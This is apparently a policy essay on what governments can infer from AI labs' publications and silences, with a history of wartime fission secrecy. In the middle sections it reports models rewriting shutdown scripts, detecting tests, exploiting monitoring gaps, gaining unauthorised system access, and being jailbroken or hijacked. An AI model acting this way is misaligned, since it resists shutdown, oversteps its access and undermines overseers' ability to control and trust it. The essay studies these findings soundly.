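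The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is strong in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of hacking for another model to learn from. This is plausible, but other evidence points to a simpler cause, which is difficulty sustaining long operations. Irregular found that Kimi K3 had the basic security knowledge and fell short mainly in keeping a long operation on track. UK AISI likewise found GLM-5.2 further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. GLM-5.3's rapid improvement also shows that a Chinese company could raise this ability greatly through further post-training, although its weights do not show whether outputs from American models contributed.

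Resemblance to an American model is also weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because the internet contains a lot of text that American models wrote. DeepSeek acknowledged in September 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper, that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and said that this was not deliberate. To distinguish deliberate distillation from accidental training on such text, an investigator would need the Chinese companies' training data and the American companies' records of who queried their models, neither of which is included in a model download.

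## What publication shows about safety methods

Governments also want to know how carefully a rival's companies handle dangerous models, because a model that escapes control or helps a terrorist could do harm in any country. They may ask which safety methods a laboratory knows, which it applies, and how its models behave. A company may publish good research on preventing misuse but skip the precautions when it is rushing to launch, and another may train its models carefully without ever writing about it.

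Research papers mostly show what a laboratory knows about safety methods. Risk policies, system cards and risk reports give a company's own account of the methods it uses or intends to use. Incident disclosures are harder to present favorably because they describe precautions that failed. Outsiders have to test a model to find out how it behaves, and they can do that most freely when they have the weights.

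### From research to policy in China

Chinese researchers publish a good deal on the safety of advanced AI. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, wrote in *Time* in August 2025 that the number of technical papers on the subject from China had more than doubled in a year. Concordia promotes this research, and any total depends on what counts as a safety paper. Many of the researchers work at universities and state-backed institutes, so their papers are better evidence of what people in China know about safety than of what companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot do.

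In July 2025 Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Developers who follow it consider the setting in which a model will run, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. They then set red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning of concrete threats. Shanghai AI Laboratory tried the method on recent models in seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It found that some models had crossed yellow lines but none a red one.

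The framework is now in version 2.0, and DeepSeek's risk policy refers to the framework's red-line categories, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A foreign reader can follow an idea from a research institute into a company's rules. This is stronger evidence than a paper alone, though a company may not apply its rules.

### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 does not discuss safety, according to one reader's online notes, written three days after the model's release in April 2026. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risks". According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) ("DeepSeek issues AI systemic risk policy"), DeepSeek wrote that a growing body of research suggests the most advanced models may already be capable of causing systemic harm.

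The policy covers four areas:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model

In these areas, DeepSeek tests what a model can do, what it tends to do and whether the precautions work, as ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) ("DeepSeek sets red lines for opening high-risk models") reports. It tests tendencies separately because a model that could deceive people but shows no tendency to is a different problem from one that does deceive them, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk policy; opening its strongest models will face stricter review").

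DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately, so it may approve a model for hosted access but not for download. When people use a model through its website or API, filters on DeepSeek's servers can block dangerous requests and answers. Downloaded weights do not include those filters, so DeepSeek will leave them out when it tests any model whose weights it plans to release.

The conditions for releasing weights depend on how the model compares with other companies' models.

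| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the best closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the best closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, approval by the ethics committee |

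DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with middling overall scores could therefore be rated L3 for cyberattacks. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can postpone the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

Comparing models in this way makes sense if the aim is to limit the harm that a release adds, because an attacker gains little from a new model when a stronger one is already free to download. But the limits shift as competitors release stronger models. If Moonshot releases a model that is better at hacking, DeepSeek's next model may drop from L2 to L1 without being any safer.

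DeepSeek also can't distinguish L2 from L3 unless it knows how dangerous the best closed models are in each area. Those models are American, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and DeepSeek would find it difficult to test them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and the public versions of the models refuse much of the dangerous work that DeepSeek would need to measure. CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which a Chinese company is unlikely to get. DeepSeek will probably have to rely heavily on what American companies and their evaluators publish, so unplanned transparency may affect which Chinese models the public can download. If those publications stopped, DeepSeek would be comparing its models with old American results, so its models would seem to reach L3 sooner and the stricter conditions would apply.

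The ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. The members come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek requires the teams that test models for safety to be independent of those that release them. Each future release must come with a statement of the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing.

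DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. If it openly releases an L3 model, foreign officials will be able to read that the company found the margin sufficient, but they may not learn how large the margin was or how the committee assessed it.

### How Chinese models behave in tests

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on software and had no obviously malicious purpose. Public jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, often made its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI also tried 31 public methods of hijacking a model through emails,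 calendar entries and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2.

The comparison with American models was uneven. CAISI tested those models with their developers' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2, running on CAISI's own servers, had only the refusals it had learned in training. Z.ai's online service may have further filters. CAISI's set-up was right for judging what someone could do with the downloaded model. If anything, it made GLM-5.2 look too safe, because a user with the weights can also remove the trained refusals.

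In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks or break into simulated networks. The model was then available only as a service, so any filters Moonshot had on it did not prevent this either. The two institutes ran the American models without their filters to measure their full ability. The results therefore show how well each model can attack, but do not allow a fair comparison of how often each one refuses.

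Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, gives a more detailed account of a Chinese model's behaviour. Evaluators tested the August version of V4 Pro through an API, with and without added filters. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, with the fee agreed in advance, but did not review or change the findings.

One test put the model in a working environment with a script, or short program, that would switch it off after it finished a task. The model rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of relevant cases without the filters and 12 percent with them. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, describes one case in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

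These percentages are a poor guide to how often V4 Pro would resist shutdown in ordinary use. In 80 percent of the runs without filters, the model showed signs of detecting the test. It might therefore have behaved better than usual or treated the script as part of a puzzle. Concordia's public summary omits the number of cases, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The evaluators urged caution about the shutdown result. They found that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods.

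The findings on jailbreaks matter more directly for a model that anyone can download. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. The filters recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but people who run the downloaded weights do not get the filters.

Concordia AI also found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area it tested. Under DeepSeek's later policy, such a model would be rated L1 in every area and could be released after the usual safety assessment, despite its weak resistance to jailbreaks. Concordia warned that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to release. DeepSeek's assessment might still catch the weak jailbreak resistance, which the tier would not show.

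Other testers found similar problems. Fangcun AI, another Chinese safety group, found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring, although its safety controls were stronger than those of earlier versions. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported this in October, a month before Concordia's results. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI had called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle. Outside testing is also spreading in China. In November Tencent worked with Fangcun and another safety company, Alice, to test its Hy4 model before release.

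### What American documents give a Chinese reader

American system cards contain results that are useful to anyone who tests models. Anthropic reported, for example, that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that this happened most in tests of shutdown resistance and similar dangers. Concordia's evaluators had the same difficulty with DeepSeek's model.

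Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as well as automated AI research and the production of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic set out its argument on misalignment as numbered claims, each with a stated degree of confidence. It called severe hidden misalignment across all situations "very unlikely" but was less sure about several of the supporting arguments.

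An appendix explains how Anthropic monitors its models when its own staff use them. The company searches transcripts automatically after the fact, tests how well those searches work, and confines models to isolated computing environments. It also uses classifiers, programs that recognise and block certain actions. A Chinese laboratory could adopt much of this without seeing a Claude model's weights. The report also showed, as public releases alone would not have, that Anthropic's most capable model on 15 July was used only internally and was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

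Anthropic also disclosed failures, several of which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had graded models in ways that put pressure on their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking from the people who monitor it. It had also trained on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and in one case failed to monitor unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. A company has little reason to invent such failures, so a rival can generally believe the disclosures, though it can't assume they are complete.

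The same applies to incident disclosures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, and staff found the fourth case only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious.

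A Chinese safety team can learn from this that the first search was inadequate and how Anthropic designed a better one. It can also learn that Anthropic keeps hundreds of millions of transcripts and can search them, which is evidence that the method is in use and not only promised.

Chinese writers draw on American companies' disclosures about safety. Zhong retold OpenAI's account of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, in which researchers had relaxed safety restrictions to measure the models' full ability but had forbidden direct internet access. He concluded that developers should set clear limits on what agents may decide and keep records that let people trace the agents' actions. Liu ended her article on DeepSeek's policy with two American examples from November. OpenAI had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had put off training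 its next model until January to improve its safeguards.

### What Anthropic's public report left out

Anthropic's internal version of the August report contained material that the public version lacked. Three METR researchers read the internal version, and their review shows how much the difference can matter.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

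An analyst in Beijing who had only the public report would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. The review is also public and corrects part of that error, but it does not include the examples. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it under the terms that applied then, which were older than those it announced in October. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

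METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) also relied on unpublished evidence. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had also used unpublished evidence in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

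A company may have good reasons to withhold such material, since describing gaps in its monitoring could help an attacker. The withheld material is not always unfavorable to the company, because it may include security measures that work only while they are secret. Still, two detailed checks of the August report found something less reassuring than Anthropic's conclusions might have led a reader to expect. A rival should be cautious about treating even a long and candid report as a full account.

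### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay signed Qing Yuan. The author warned that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. A digest on the journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November.

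Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports Sheehan's view but adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The essay does not call for slowing AI development. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

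The essay credits the World Bank for figures on global inequality in AI but names no source for the signs of models breaking free. These likely came from American disclosures. OpenAI had described the Hugging Face break-in four months earlier, and *Qiushi*'s website had published Zhong's commentary on it within days. Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming are credited as editors of both that commentary and the November digest. The term "intelligence explosion" also comes from the West, where the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced it in 1965.

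But Chinese evidence was available too. Fangcun's finding that a DeepSeek model could disable shutdown software had been in the news for almost three weeks. Concordia's results can't have been a source, because they came out nine days after the essay. A reader can reasonably conclude only that American disclosures probably contributed to the warning. Without a citation or an account from the author, outsiders can't tell how much.

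American analysts read Chinese statements in the same way. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, collects Chinese officials' remarks about risk, including a call to prevent AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". These remarks help show what Chinese leaders are willing to say in public, but they are poor evidence of what happens inside a laboratory, because an official may know little about the laboratory's precautions and the laboratory may not have acted on the warning.

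### When policy and practice differ

The main objection to using safety publications as evidence is that companies may not follow the practices they publish, and may take safety measures they never publish. Liu doubted that AI companies would keep their safety commitments when these conflicted with commercial interests, and DeepSeek's policy is too new to show whether the company follows it. But Concordia found the August version of V4 Pro much safer than the April version, and DeepSeek released the August version more than three months before it published the policy. Anyone who relied on DeepSeek's documents that summer could have wrongly concluded that the company was doing nothing about safety.

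Open weights avoid much of this problem because outsiders can test the model regardless of what its developer has written. If DeepSeek releases a model that it says is safe enough to download, CAISI can run it without filters and try to make it help with an attack. Developers who expect such tests also have a reason not to exaggerate their models' safety. But these tests happen after release, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so exposing a false assurance may not prevent harm.

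Tests of a released model also cannot show how a laboratory protects its weights from theft, monitors the models its own staff use, or responds when a training run goes wrong. Those practices matter most for unreleased models, and METR's reviewers changed their view of Anthropic because of evidence about its internal monitoring. American officials have no comparable evidence about DeepSeek or Moonshot. They could be badly wrong if they treated a good score on a downloaded model as proof that a laboratory is careful.

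Chinese officials can seldom check American accounts against a model's behaviour in the same way. Concordia included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its comparison, but had to use it through hosted access, with whatever safeguards OpenAI had added.

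## What can be inferred when publication stops

A rival can also learn from the absence of papers or releases where it would expect them. The best-documented case dates from 1939 to 1942, when physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission and a Soviet physicist serving in the army noticed.

### The fission papers

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in the city, had been thinking about a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. If each split atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms, and the energy might drive a power station or a bomb. According to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, this general idea was common knowledge in 1939, though physicists expected any weapon to be the next generation's work. Szilard wanted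 to hide the measurements that would show whether a chain reaction was possible.

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the attempt from letters and cables. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that he might later cable to propose holding back results. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority vote, and he asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the Columbia papers.

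On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a second American group promised support.

The French refused to join the pact because they doubted that every laboratory would keep to it. If someone else published first, they might lose the credit and then the funding for nuclear power research. They had also read a news report that wrongly suggested an American group had already announced the main result. On 7 April they sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, higher than the true figure of about 2.5. After it appeared, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries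 began official research.

When war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans continued. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. That spring he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a prediction that reactors could make a new bomb material, later named plutonium. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a discovery from Berkeley that was the first step towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

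Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. A committee of physicists approved the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, so authors risked losing less credit than the French had feared losing in 1939. The censorship was complete within weeks, without any government involvement.

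### Flerov's letter

That same spring, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered in Leningrad that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. The *Physical Review* printed their short report in 1940, and no American physicist responded in print. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, attributes the lack of response to a decision not to reveal American interest. That is plausible, since any American reply would have had to pass Breit's committee.

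Flerov joined the Soviet forces after the German invasion of June 1941 and trained as an air force engineer. Early in 1942 he looked through foreign journals for responses to his discovery. He found none, nor any new papers on fission, and concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home.

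Flerov was right, but he reached his conclusion nearly two years after the papers stopped. Open papers on uranium had disappeared by the middle of 1940, according to Boris Dyakov's 2013 history of the Ioffe Institute, where Flerov had worked. Soviet physicists went on studying fission for another year, and apparently none of them drew the same conclusion. Readers easily overlook missing papers unless they are waiting for a particular one, as Flerov was.

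The scarcity of fission papers could also have had an innocent explanation, because many American physicists had moved to other war work. Time's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942) reported that an American Physical Society meeting had heard only 50 papers instead of the usual 150 or more. But papers on fission had become scarce more than a year before the United States entered the war, while other physics continued to appear.

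An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals would have drawn the wrong conclusion. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton sent a Soviet journal the second half of a review of fission, with a sound estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need. It was not published until 1983. The German invasion had stopped nearly all Soviet nuclear research, though the gap might have looked like the start of a secret bomb project. German physicists had fallen silent too, and Allied fears of a German bomb proved exaggerated.

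Popular accounts often trace the Soviet bomb to Flerov's letter. A Global Times article of March 2025 tells Chinese readers that a halt in journal publication revealed the American project, though it adds that Stalin may never have seen the letter. Soviet spies had sent far more information. In October 1941 Moscow received the Maud Report, in which a British committee concluded that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb and that Britain could build one within a few years.

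At first nothing happened, as the historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). German troops were approaching Moscow. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the British might be luring the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. Stalin ordered a small project on 28 September 1942, after more reports arrived, including some about German work.

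The letters probably helped bring the subject to officials' attention. One of them reached Sergei Kaftanov, who handled science for the wartime leadership, and Dyakov dates the first official decisions to May 1942. In June a government commission recalled Flerov from the army. But scientists' appeals had failed before. In February 1941 V.A. Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, had asked the defence commissar for a uranium laboratory, citing mostly foreign papers (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). By 1942 there was evidence, mostly from spies, that other countries were building a bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit the secret reports with changing the Kremlin's mind. The New York Review of Books, in its 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, doubts that the letter alone would have made a difference.

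The spies also supplied information that missing papers could not. When Igor Kurchatov, who led the new project, read the Maud Report late in 1942, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Flerov's evidence, the missing papers, would have been harder to fake. A few British officers could have forged a report, but faking the silence would have required many physicists to stop publishing their discoveries. The missing papers could have served as a check on the documents Beria distrusted, but there is no sign that anyone in Moscow used them that way.

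### The graphite measurements

Flerov could infer that a project existed, but not how the Americans meant to carry it out. One result they were hiding concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was very scarce.

In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption of neutrons at 3.0 millibarns, low enough for a graphite reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper. Fermi agreed to keep the result secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, also asked him to.

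Nine months later Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and got 7.5 millibarns for carbon, with a margin of error of one millibarn. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8, so Bothe judged graphite unsuitable. Germany then depended on heavy water from Norway, which Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly cut off, as *Piles of piles* (2020) recounts. Fermi built the first working reactor from graphite in Chicago in December 1942. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have led the Germans back to graphite and changed the course of the war.

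More recent work makes this less likely. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who believed that Bothe had measured correctly but that his graphite contained impurities in amounts too small for chemists to detect. *Walther Bothe's Graphite* (Reed, 2020) calls the result mistaken but the experiment well conceived. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the wartime figures with modern data. Bothe's graphite had an absorption cross-section of about 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the purest graphite made for the Chicago reactor. The main cause was boron, which made up only about seven atoms in a million of the German material.

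Wilhelm Hanle of the University of Göttingen found the boron in April 1941. By February 1942 the German army knew about it but considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. American manufacturers had an exceptionally clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, whereas Germany was short of coke even for making steel. Park and colleagues conclude that giving up graphite was reasonable.

The Germans would therefore have learned little about carbon from Fermi's figure that they did not learn within a year or so anyway. The figure was also too low for the commercial graphite he had used, and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. But publication in 1940, before the German army lost interest in the whole project, would have shown that leading American physicists thought graphite promising. We can only guess whether German war planners would then have given their physicists scarce coke,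 and Park and colleagues think it very unlikely.

### Why readers treat silence as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied what buyers should infer when a seller says nothing about quality. They assumed that the seller knows the product's quality and can prove it at no cost, and that buyers know this. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If buyers assume that silent sellers are average, at 50, every seller above 50 gains by revealing the truth. The remaining silent sellers then average 25, so every seller above 25 reveals as well. This continues until only the worst sellers have no reason to reveal their quality, and buyers are right to assume the worst of any seller who stays silent.

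Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure is costly, for instance because competitors learn from it, sellers below a certain quality stay silent. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs a seller the equivalent of 20 points, everyone below 40 stays silent, and buyers value silent sellers at their average of 20. A seller at exactly 40 would also be left with 20 after the cost of disclosure, and so gains nothing by disclosing. Silence still suggests low quality, but a buyer cannot distinguish a 5 from a 35. At a cost of 50 points nobody discloses, and buyers learn nothing from silence.

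In 1985 Ronald Dye considered buyers who cannot tell whether a seller has anything to disclose. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half the sellers do not know their own. A seller who knows its quality is below about 41 can then stay silent and pass for one of them. Buyers rate a silent seller at about 41, not far below the average of 50.

Both exceptions apply to AI developers, because disclosure can help their competitors and outsiders often do not know whether a company has run a given test. Z.ai did not report how well GLM-5.2 resists hijacking, but the model withstood all of CAISI's attempts, so a reader who took the company's silence as a sign of weakness would have been wrong.

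These theories also assume that sellers want to look good. A company looking for customers wants to seem capable, so if it leaves out a standard coding score, the score was probably poor. But a government with a secret weapons project wants its rival to think it has nothing. The fission physicists were hiding successes, and an analyst who took their silence as a sign of failure would have been wrong.

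### How much silence should change an estimate

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival laboratory has a secret programme on some method. Suppose also that the laboratory would publish nothing about the method in 80 percent of cases if the programme exists, and in 10 percent of cases if it does not.

Among 1,000 such laboratories, 100 have a programme and 80 of those are silent. Of the other 900, 90 are silent. A programme therefore exists in 80 of the 170 silent laboratories, or 47 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

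(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.47

Now suppose that 60 percent of the laboratories without a programme are silent because of commercial secrecy. That adds 540 silent laboratories to the 80 silent ones that have a programme, and the estimate rises only to 13 percent. The estimate depends on how much more common silence is among laboratories with a programme than among those without one. It is eight times as common in the first case and only a third more common in the second.

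By the same arithmetic, a sudden stop is more informative than constant secrecy. A laboratory that has never published will be silent whether or not it has a secret programme, so its silence leaves the estimate at 10 percent. Suppose a laboratory that has published every year has a 50 percent chance of stopping this year if it has started a secret programme, and a 5 percent chance otherwise. If it stops, the estimate rises from 10 to 53 percent. All these numbers are invented to show the method.

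| Situation | Chance of silence with a programme | Chance of silence without one | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence is otherwise rare | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Commercial secrecy is common | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| The laboratory has never published | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| The laboratory stops after publishing every year | 50% | 5% | 53% |

A second year of silence adds much less evidence than the first, because a laboratory that has stopped publishing for any reason tends to stay stopped. When the stop is sudden, analysts can compare its date with that of a new law, a change of management or a shortage of money. If several laboratories stop together, the evidence of a secret programme is stronger only if they had no shared innocent reason, such as a new publication rule. Analysts can estimate how often innocent stops occur from past ones. The chance that a secret programme would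 cause a stop is much harder to estimate, because few such programmes are known.

### Silence in AI

Since the GPT-4 report of 2023, the leading American companies have rarely published their training methods. A Chinese analyst who finds no OpenAI paper on a method can therefore conclude very little. Chinese companies publish more, so an American analyst can learn more when one of them stops.

DeepSeek left chip-hours and training cost out of the opening pages of its V4 report, after giving both in V3's. It may have wanted to hide which chips it used, but it also had reason to expect the press to misread another cost figure, and V4's training was harder to sum up in one number. Given these more ordinary explanations, the omission should raise suspicion only slightly.

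Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed was a more visible break with past practice, but API revenue explains it well enough. Other companies announce what they withhold, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that they had restricted access to some cryptography findings. In these cases, readers don't have to infer that the withheld work exists. If a developer doesn't announce a model, outsiders can notice its absence only if the developer usually releases models on a schedule.

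Readers who know that a company is hiding a method may still guess it wrongly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how the model was trained. Many outside researchers supposed that o1 relied on an elaborate search through possible answers. They learned more four months later from DeepSeek's R1 paper, which reported that a simpler form of reinforcement learning gave similar results and that DeepSeek's own experiments with search had failed. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, then said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

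Authors who stop publishing are another possible sign of secret work. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford showed in 2025 that such authors could be tracked when they traced the careers of more than 200 authors of DeepSeek papers. Their purpose was to study where China's talent comes from. But AI researchers change jobs often, and many move to companies that publish little. In some of its reports, DeepSeek has marked the names of authors who had left the company, which helps readers distinguish a departure from a move to secret work. The sign would be stronger if several specialists in one subject stopped publishing at the same time while staying with the same employer.

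Speculation about a single person is especially unreliable. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, largely disappeared from public view after he helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive for a few days in November 2023. Many people online asked what Sutskever had seen, and some guessed that it was a dangerous breakthrough. In sworn testimony in 2025, he instead described a long conflict over Altman's honesty and management.

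There is little public evidence that either government has detected a secret AI programme from missing papers, although any such analysis would probably be classified. The closest parallel is in supercomputing. Chinese machines led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, from 2013 until 2018. By 2021 specialists believed that China had two machines faster than the one in first place, but their owners had not entered them in the ranking. American sanctions on Chinese supercomputing centres gave the owners a reason to keep quiet. The specialists had evidence beyond the missing entries, because Chinese scientists had described work on one of the machines in a paper that won the field's best-known prize that year.

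## Whether seeing a rival's progress makes a race safer

A government that fears losing a race may press its laboratories to hurry, and a laboratory in a hurry may skip safety work. The argument that open publication reduces this danger has four premises:

1. Publication gives each side a roughly true picture of the gap between them.
2. A true picture keeps each side from exaggerating the other's progress.
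3. A side that is less afraid takes more time over safety.
4. Published safety methods spread to the other side.

There is some evidence for each premise, but there are serious objections. The argument also leaves out the risk that a rival reading a publication to judge its competitor's progress will learn something useful from it.

### How true the picture is

American officials can judge fairly accurately how capable Chinese models are. Most direct tests put the gap between Chinese and American models at about four to eight months, so an official who reads the results is unlikely to think that China is years behind or already ahead.

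Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that such measurements tell governments much about the balance of power. Analysts can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often imprecise. Two governments could therefore draw different conclusions, and each might expect to win a confrontation. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ only by months, but no benchmark measures how much advantage a six-month lead would give in a war.

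The picture is also lopsided, since Chinese institutes cannot download the best American models. Publication may therefore calm Washington more than Beijing.

### Whether the truth is calming

Ignorance of a rival's progress has caused exaggerated fear. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". US Air Force estimates credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that by 1961, when American officials learned that they had been wrong, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Nobody outside could check Khrushchev's boast, but anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, which makes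 bluffing much harder.

However, the United States kept building long-range missiles after it learned the truth, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Correct information may arrive too late to stop a programme that already has money and supporters, and fear of the Soviet Union was probably not the only motive for the American programme.

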